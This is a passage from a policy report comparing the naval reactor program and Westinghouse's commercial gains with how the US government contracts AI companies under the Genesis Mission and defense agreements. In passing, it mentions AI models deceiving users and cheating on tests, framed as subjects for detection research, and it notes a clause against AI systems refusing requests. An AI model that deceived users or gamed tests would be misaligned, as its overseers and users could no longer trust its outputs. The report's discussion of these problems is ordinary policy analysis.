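Even if every light-water reactor counts as a descendant, the total is only about 355. The Soviet pressurized-water reactors do not belong among the descendants, because Soviet engineers developed them in their own institutes, alongside submarine reactors. The first large Soviet one began supplying power in 1964. The engineers may well have learned from published American work, but they did not build under license from Westinghouse.

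Without the Soviet plants, about 305 reactors remain, or 70 percent of the total. These still include boiling-water reactors, whose basic design came from Argonne. Excluding those leaves about 215 Western pressurized-water reactors, roughly half the total. There is a strong case that these descend from naval reactors. France's reactors came from a Westinghouse license, for example, and South Korea based its standard design on Combustion Engineering's System 80.

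According to the same talk, Naval Reactors developed zirconium for fuel elements, hafnium for control rods, and pumps that let no radioactive water escape. These contributions spread more widely than the reactor type did, so many more plants could fairly be called "influenced by naval reactors" than "descended from the *Nautilus*".

### Naval standards and Milton Shaw

Rickover's methods for building and running reactors did not spread as easily as the designs. According to the Naval Submarine League talk, which is sympathetic to Naval Reactors, many of the utilities ordering plants in the late 1950s and 1960s did not know enough to be responsible customers, and their engineering firms and component suppliers had not prepared for nuclear work. The results were construction delays, large overruns and unreliable plants.

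Part of the problem was that civilian reactors went to 61 utilities, whereas Naval Reactors was a single expert customer that bought many similar plants over decades. Only six of the utilities acted as their own engineers, and only seven managed their own construction. A utility with one reactor could hardly justify a staff like Rickover's, and nobody could make all the utilities buy to the same standard.

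The Commission tried to change this through Milton Shaw, Rickover's former project manager for the nuclear carrier *Enterprise*. In the mid-1960s Shaw became director of the Commission's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, which was responsible for civilian reactors. He modeled the division on Naval Reactors and recruited former members of Rickover's staff. He also got Rickover to provide the engineering standards from Shippingport and the quality-assurance documents for the *Enterprise*'s eight reactors, and shared them with the committees that wrote civilian standards.

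Quality assurance means checking and recording each step of the work, so that a buyer can later prove, for instance, who welded a pipe and how an inspector tested it. Yankee Rowe's owners lacked such records for their pressure vessel, and this contributed to the plant's closure.

Shaw had no authority over licensing, and the Commission's regulators gave him less help than he expected. According to the talk, one Commissioner had to insist that companies comply with the new quality-assurance standard instead of treating it as advice. The regulators then applied it only to systems important to safety, and the industry strongly resisted anything broader. Naval Reactors saw standards as a way to pass on what engineers had learned, while companies tended to see them as a form of government control.

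The companies also had a practical argument against adopting Rickover's methods. A submarine crew depends on its reactor for propulsion far from any repair yard, so the Navy could justify paying a great deal for reliability, while a utility had to compete with coal on price. John McCone had predicted in 1958 that civilian companies would find Rickover's methods too expensive.

Shaw also cancelled many of the Commission's reactor projects and concentrated on a sodium-cooled breeder. Another article from the Naval Submarine League describes the breeder program as applying Rickover's management approach more formally than the early naval program had. The breeder program did not produce a commercial reactor, and Congress stopped funding its main demonstration plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee, in 1983. Strict management could improve the quality of the work, but it could not create demand for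 breeders when uranium was plentiful. Shaw may also have strengthened light water's position by narrowing the alternatives.

Naval training reached the civilian industry mostly through the officers and sailors whom utilities gradually learned to hire when they left the service. The Navy selected its reactor officers carefully, taught them theory and then trained them on working prototypes. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, at a plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, made the need for better training hard to ignore. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards, and its first head was Dennis Wilkinson, the first commander of the *Nautilus*. Naval training therefore had its greatest civilian influence after utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

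### What the public received in return

The government took no share in the reactor businesses that its naval work had helped to create. It owned the patents from Bettis but did not use them to collect a return from the industry. Its main return was indirect, through the electricity that nuclear stations supply to the public, now about 19 percent of the American total. Customers of the utilities with turnkey contracts also benefited from the vendors' losses, although customers of many later plants paid for overruns.

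Government support continued after the companies entered the market. In the hearings that led to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits a plant owner's liability for an accident, Westinghouse and General Electric said they would not sell commercial reactors without such protection. Charles Weaver, the first head of Bettis, testified that Westinghouse could not risk its financial stability on a fairly small project. Economists disagree widely about the value of this protection. The lowest estimate in the Department of Energy study is about $14 billion through 2005, in 2010 dollars. The Commission spent about $12.7 billion, also in 2010 dollars, on civilian power reactor research between 1954 and 1972.

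In October 2025 the government negotiated a direct share for the first time, when Westinghouse and its owners, the investment company Brookfield and the uranium producer Cameco, announced a partnership with it to build at least $80 billion worth of new reactors in the United States. According to the law firm Willkie's *US Government and Westinghouse Strike $80bn Nuclear Reactor Deal* (2025), this could mean eight of Westinghouse's large AP1000 plants, or a mixture of large and small ones. The AP1000 is a pressurized-water reactor whose emergency cooling relies largely on natural circulation, which the Naval Submarine League talk also associates with Naval Reactors.

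According to World Nuclear News' *Brookfield, Cameco team with US government for AP1000 deployment*, the US government would receive 20 percent of any cash that Westinghouse distributes above a total of $17.5 billion. If Westinghouse distributed $20 billion, for example, the government would get $500 million, which is 20 percent of the $2.5 billion above that threshold.

This right takes effect only once the government makes a final investment decision and signs definitive agreements for at least $80 billion of reactors. According to Parameter's *Cameco and Brookfield Secure $80 Billion Nuclear Reactor Deal with U.S. Government*, the government could also require a stock-market listing if it would value Westinghouse at $30 billion or more by January 2029, and would then receive a warrant to buy a 20 percent stake. When the partners announced the plan, the transaction had not yet closed and,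 as Nuclear Engineering International's *US govt signs Westinghouse NPP plan* noted, they gave no timetable for construction.

The agreement gives the government a return on the new support it is expected to provide, arranging financing and helping with permits, and does not repay the work at Bettis. The original Westinghouse sold its nuclear business in 1999, and the business has changed owners several times since, so the shareholders who gained from the naval contracts would not be the ones sharing the proceeds.

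## What the case shows about AI companies working for a public project

American AI companies already work for the government while selling the same kind of technology to businesses and the public. Under terms that the Department of Energy published in 2026, they can usually keep title to what they invent, whereas the government owned the inventions that came out of Bettis. The reactor history is most useful as evidence about know-how, because Westinghouse gained a commercial advantage from public work without owning the patents. It is a weaker guide to bargaining, because Westinghouse needed a government contract to learn about reactors, while AI companies developed their technology mostly with private money.

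A company makes a general AI model by training it on a very large collection of text and other data, using thousands of specialized chips. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers. Fine-tuning adapts a general model to a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Frontier labs are the companies that make the most capable models, called frontier models.

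### Proposals for a public AI project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) thought this model too narrow and preferred the Apollo program, which drew on the whole of society.

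Other proposals give companies more definite roles. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an allied project led by the United States, with one main contractor and subcontractors from several countries, as in the Joint Strike Fighter program. Chip designers, cloud providers and AI developers would take part, and the pilot project would not compete with them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research center for the Commerce Department. Of these proposals, this one is closest to Bettis in form, because such a center has a long-term relationship with one sponsoring agency. However, the center would give the government technical advice, whereas Bettis designed reactors.

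Poneman (2024), a former deputy secretary of energy, compared AI work directly with nuclear contracting in *Putting [the Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*. He recalled that President Roosevelt hired DuPont and Union Carbide for the Manhattan Project because the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to do the work alone. The Department of Energy still hires contractors to run its national laboratories. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* stresses that the government planned and coordinated the projects in which private companies helped to enrich uranium and build the lunar module, whereas nobody does this for AGI.

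Unlike Westinghouse, DuPont and Union Carbide did not go on to sell power reactors, so these comparisons leave out the problem of a contractor using public work to build a commercial business. The comparisons with Westinghouse and General Electric below are this report's own inferences from the reactor history.

### The Genesis Mission's terms

The largest civilian example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) compares it to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". The order required the Secretary of Energy to set "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of the results, but did not specify what those policies should be.

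An article from the Alexander Hamilton Society criticizes the Genesis Mission as a platform for government laboratories that has no way to draw on the scale of private industry. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* nonetheless lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the partners. In 2026 the department also offered $293 million for projects on more than two dozen scientific and industrial problems, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026) explains that the department pays either a fixed price for each completed milestone or the project's costs.

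The ownership terms appear in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of templates that the parties complete for each project:

- A company may keep "the entire right, title, and interest" in each invention. The government gets a free, permanent license to use the invention for its own purposes, including building scientific AI models.
- The government can require the company to license an invention to others in certain cases, for example if the company is not putting it to use.
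- In an open project, the government has unlimited rights in all the data it receives, so it can publish them or give them to a competitor. In a proprietary project, the company can keep its data and models confidential for a set period, usually up to five years.
- Each party owns what it develops alone. For fine-tuned models, the parties choose between ownership by the developer, joint ownership, and a split in which the laboratory owns the training code and the company owns the weights for the particular task.
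- Technology that a company brings to the project remains its own. The others may use it only for the project.
- For two years after a proprietary project, the company needs permission to share nonpublic results with foreign-owned firms. Products based on an invention must normally come from American factories.

The parties also choose who may deploy the finished model. Under one option, the company can distribute it in the United States, and the department agrees not to distribute nonpublic material outside the government for two years, except to its contractors. Under the other, the department and the laboratory's contractor have the right to deploy the model, and the company may use it but cannot pass it on to customers.

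Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) applies nearly the same data terms to a contractor-operated laboratory, but only for work under this funding call. The Genesis terms' default rule on title to inventions is the opposite of the Atomic Energy Commission's.

They also give the government less control over the company. A conflict-of-interest article requires the company to adopt a policy, report any conflict and work out a plan with the department to deal with it, but does not require separate staff or bar the company from selling related products. Another article prevents the department's technical representative from ordering work outside the agreed scope. Rickover's engineers worked under a similar formal limit but had much more influence in practice.

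### The defense contracts

In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. That ceiling is a poor guide to actual spending. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the potential value of OpenAI's agreement as just under $2 million.

A lawsuit later produced more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes an information-sharing clause that appears in all four agreements. Under the clause, the department can give the companies "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", along with briefings on missions and threats to guide how they develop and release technology. The companies brief the department on how their models perform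 and on likely advances.

The contracts also provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. If a company finds that its model fails at a military task, it may be able to correct the same weakness in its commercial model. Rickover told Congress that contractors valued this kind of learning more than patents. It is unclear from The Intercept's account who owns new training methods that come out of the work.

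An amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI to place engineers with military units. Rickover kept his representatives at a distance from the contractors, whereas under this amendment the contractor's staff work alongside the customer. That should help the military use the models, but it also lets the company learn in detail what the military needs.

### One general model for every customer

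Westinghouse could give the Navy its own laboratory because a submarine reactor was a distinct product that no utility would buy. The same general AI model, however, can help a shop write advertisements and an intelligence agency summarize reports. If a company adapts such a model for the government, a dedicated laboratory can handle the adaptation, but most of the expense and know-how go into the general model.

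The government could avoid this by training a general model of its own. In August 2026 the Department of Energy took a step in that direction with its Genesis Open Models Initiative, which aims to produce models for science and publish their weights (Department of Energy, 2026). The department asked both companies and universities to contribute. A public laboratory could concentrate on these models as Bettis concentrated on the submarine reactor.

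Such a laboratory would lose one of the advantages of a commercial business. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier lab, describes how customers' use of a model produces corrections and unusual cases that help the company train the next one. The revenue also pays for more chips and researchers. Bettis could learn what it needed to improve a reactor from prototypes and the Navy's own ships, without thousands of paying customers.

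A dedicated laboratory is easiest to justify for work that does not depend on a mass market, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities or adapting them to secret data. Keeping a separate general-purpose model at the frontier would be much harder.

### Separate staff, computers and weights

Some physical separation already exists. Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to move Venado, a supercomputer that would run OpenAI's models, to a classified network it shares with two other weapons laboratories. This arrangement lets researchers use a commercial model without sending secret questions through OpenAI's ordinary service.

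Separate weights protect against another kind of leak. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so a version fine-tuned on secret documents should not go back to the company's main servers. The Genesis templates include a related precaution for ordinary projects, limiting partners to cloud services that do not keep their data or train on it.

Using both separate computers and separate weights for government work could provide much of the secrecy of a guarded site, but it would not give the government the control that Rickover had over the work at Bettis. A company that runs a separate computer for the government can still assign its best researchers to its next commercial model.

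People are the hardest part of a public project to separate from a company's commercial work. Even Rickover's system did not stop senior managers from leaving Bettis for Westinghouse's other nuclear businesses. AI researchers may be even more mobile. According to jhallard, they can move freely between companies because California does not have noncompete agreements. A contract could more easily limit assignments inside the company, for example by barring researchers from training commercial models for a year after they leave the public project. But that rule would give researchers a reason to avoid the project, and it would not apply to those who resigned from the company.

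A separate site would probably also protect AI methods less well than it protected reactor designs. A useful change to a training program might fit on a page, and a competitor that understood it could use it without building anything like a zirconium factory. But jhallard writes that frontier labs have no reliable recipe and depend on the judgment of a few specialists. A method may be easy to describe but hard to use well, as with Shippingport's fuel. Still, a researcher who changes jobs takes both the description of the method and the experience of using it.

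### Who would own training methods and safety techniques

Under the Genesis templates, ownership of a training method depends on its form. If the method is patentable, the company that invented it can keep title. The code that implements it is an "AI artifact", like weights, prompts and tests, and belongs to whoever developed it. The templates define data as "recorded information", so they cover little of what researchers remember about which experiments failed and why. The government could not have owned that kind of knowledge at Bettis either.

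The government's license covers only its own use of an invention. Another company could use the invention while working for the government, but not in its own products. The public might therefore pay for a better way to train models, and only one of the companies could sell models trained that way.

This matters more for a safety technique, such as a test that shows when a model is deceiving its users. The public benefits most if every company uses the technique, and a company that kept it secret would leave its rivals' products more dangerous. The templates let the government demand licenses to a patented invention to meet "health or safety needs". That power might cover an AI safety technique, but Rickover complained in the 1970s that agencies never used such rights. It also applies only to inventions, so it would not help with an unpatented test or a confidential dataset.

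A contract could give the government title to safety techniques and leave other methods to the company, but the two would be hard to tell apart. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. A company would have good reason to claim that a valuable discovery was not safety work.

### What publication would do

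The published reports on Shippingport carried little military risk, and rivals still needed factories and years of practice to use them. An AI company that already has enough chips could start testing a published training method at once. Publication would therefore help a capable rival more quickly than it did in the reactor industry, though it would do little for a company that could not afford to train a large model.

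Published weights spread further, because anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. This can help a university study proteins, for example, but it could also help someone design a pathogen.

The effect depends on what the project publishes. A report on how a model cheated on a test would mostly help other companies catch the same behavior. A cheaper way to train models to find software flaws would help both defenders and attackers. The Genesis templates call for a safety assessment, including attempts to misuse the model, before the release of anything that could enable serious harm. The partners may then restrict access to the most dangerous results or keep them private.

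The restrictions on foreign use make an exception for public release. A company that needs permission to share a result with a foreign firm may still release it free to the general public, including that firm, though export controls and the safety assessment would still apply. The rules prevent private deals with foreign firms while allowing open research, but they would give no protection if publishing a result were itself dangerous.

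### Bargaining power and the speed of change

In 1948 the government owned the nuclear fuel, controlled the secrets and was the only customer for reactors, so Westinghouse accepted a small fee to learn the business. AI companies already have their own models, customers and researchers. They also spend far more than the $293 million in the Genesis funding call. According to jhallard, frontier labs have signed contracts to buy computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars.

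Anthropic has shown that a company can refuse the government's terms. Early in 2026 it declined to put its models on classified networks under a new agreement unless the contract banned their use for domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred it from government work, but a federal judge overturned the decision in August. The Defense Department reached agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government could not force Anthropic to accept its terms, but it could turn to Anthropic's competitors. Rickover likewise valued having a second company that could design water-cooled reactors.

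The resulting disputes were mostly about how the government could use the models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* claims that the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) found that the published text allows "all lawful purposes" and gives OpenAI no separate right to forbid a lawful use. It adds that restating a legal limit in the contract can still help, because OpenAI could then treat a violation as a breach. After public criticism, OpenAI and the department agreed on further protections against domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lawfare reports that the agency that handles much civilian purchasing has drafted a clause to stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a company's own policies.

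The government has things that AI companies want, including scientific data, secret test problems and help with power supplies and permits. It can trade these for better terms, but they give it much less leverage than its legal monopoly on reactors did.

AI also changes much faster than reactor technology did. The first submarine reactor took more than four years to go from contract to working prototype. jhallard estimates that if the government took a frontier model from a company, the model would fall behind the best commercial ones within three months. Within a year, hobbyists might be able to run something better.

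The Genesis templates give a company up to two years after it reports an invention to decide whether to keep title to it. A valuable AI method could be out of date before its ownership was settled. For an AI project, the date when commercial staff are allowed to start using a discovery may therefore matter more than who eventually owns the patent.

### The case for each approach

The best argument for strict separation is that a public project needs people who put it first. The Navy had such people at Bettis but not, in the early years, at Knolls. Separation could also reduce conflicts of interest. The defense contracts call for companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the public needs independent assessments. Strict separation makes most sense for work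 that involves secrets or dangerous abilities, but the project may then lose the best researchers and fall behind the commercial models.

Supporters of commercial use can argue that it gives companies a reason to contribute their best people and technology, and that the public would benefit sooner from better products. A company that profits from a publicly funded discovery can return part of the profit, something the government never asked of Westinghouse in the 1950s. The 2025 Westinghouse agreement shows that the government can now negotiate such terms. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in AI companies and that the government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel.

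A share of the whole company would avoid arguments about which products used a particular method. But it would also give the government a financial interest in a company it has to regulate, so officials might hesitate to delay a profitable model for safety reasons.

Open licensing would treat publicly funded discoveries as public property, as Rickover wanted. Every company could use them on the same terms, so the first contractor would find it harder to dominate the market, though the Yankee order suggests that contractor would keep some advantage. Open licensing is the strongest option for safety techniques, but it is riskier for methods that make models more capable. The government could limit licenses to companies with good security, but small companies might not qualify.

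Absorbing AI companies into a government project would remove the commercial businesses that might otherwise benefit from the public work. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* predicts that the leading labs will "voluntarily" merge into such a project once AGI seems close, because a startup cannot run the country's most important defense program. Security is the most convincing reason for such a merger. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights.

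There is also an economic argument for public ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier proposes running AI somewhat like a public water or electricity service, but only if investors abandon the companies.

One argument against absorbing AI companies into the government, made by jhallard, is that the government could lose what made them valuable. Key researchers could leave, customers could switch to competitors, and the company would soon fall behind. This is a thought experiment by someone who knows the labs from the inside, and a national emergency might persuade more people to stay than he expects. The Cairo Review adds that a takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, liability and the Constitution. It expects the labs to remain private but operate more like defense contractors, with security clearances, mandatory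 reports and government priority in a crisis.

A contractor-operated laboratory is a middle option between a government takeover and an ordinary contract. Because the government owned Bettis, it could eventually replace Westinghouse without closing the laboratory. If it owned the computers, model weights and records of an AI project, it could similarly keep the project running when a company left, though it would still have to persuade the researchers to stay.

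### A hypothetical contract

Suppose the government hires an AI company for two years to build a model that designs safer power grids. In month 6 the company's project team discovers a way to train models with 30 percent less computing. A safety review ends in month 9. In month 10 the company plans to start training a new commercial model, which would cost $1 billion with the old method. Three American rivals plan training runs of the same size in month 12.

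The contract could handle the discovery in the following ways. The dates and the payment are invented.

| | Strict separation | Commercial use with a public share | Open licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public project may use it | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Company's commercial staff may use it | Month 24 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| American rivals may use it | Month 24 | Month 21, for a royalty | Month 9 |
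| Company's saving on its next model | None | $300 million | $300 million |
| Company's payment to the government | None | $60 million | None |
| Rivals' total saving in month 12 | None | None | $900 million |

Under strict separation, the commercial model costs the full $1 billion, and the company has to keep the project team away from that training run because the team already knows the method. If the commercial staff independently discover something similar in month 14, the company will want to use it, and the government will want proof that nobody passed it on. Dated records of both teams' experiments could help show whether the discovery was independent. The Genesis templates already require partners to keep training records detailed enough to reproduce their results.

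Under the shared-return contract, the company pays the government 20 percent of its saving, or $60 million, and keeps $240 million. It also has exclusive use of the method for a year after the safety review. Since the ranking of frontier models can change within months, a year might be enough to win customers who never return to the company's rivals. The government would have to decide whether $60 million was a fair price for that advantage.

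Open licensing saves the industry the most money, $1.2 billion on the four training runs. The company still has three more months of experience with the method than anyone else. But each company could use its savings to train a more powerful model. If the government is worried about how fast AI is advancing, the larger total savings may count against open licensing.

The answer changes if the team instead discovers a reliable test for deception. Strict separation would keep the test out of commercial models for 15 months after the safety review, and the shared-return contract would keep it from rivals for a year. Open licensing in month 9 would be clearly better unless the details also showed developers how to make deception harder to detect.

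The actual Genesis terms for a proprietary project are closest to the shared-return contract, but they don't include the payment. If the company had made the discovery alone, it could keep the patent, but it would have to consult its partners before using the project's code in a product. The government could use the method for its own work. Without the company's permission, rivals might have to wait until month 66 for the code, when it would probably have little commercial value.
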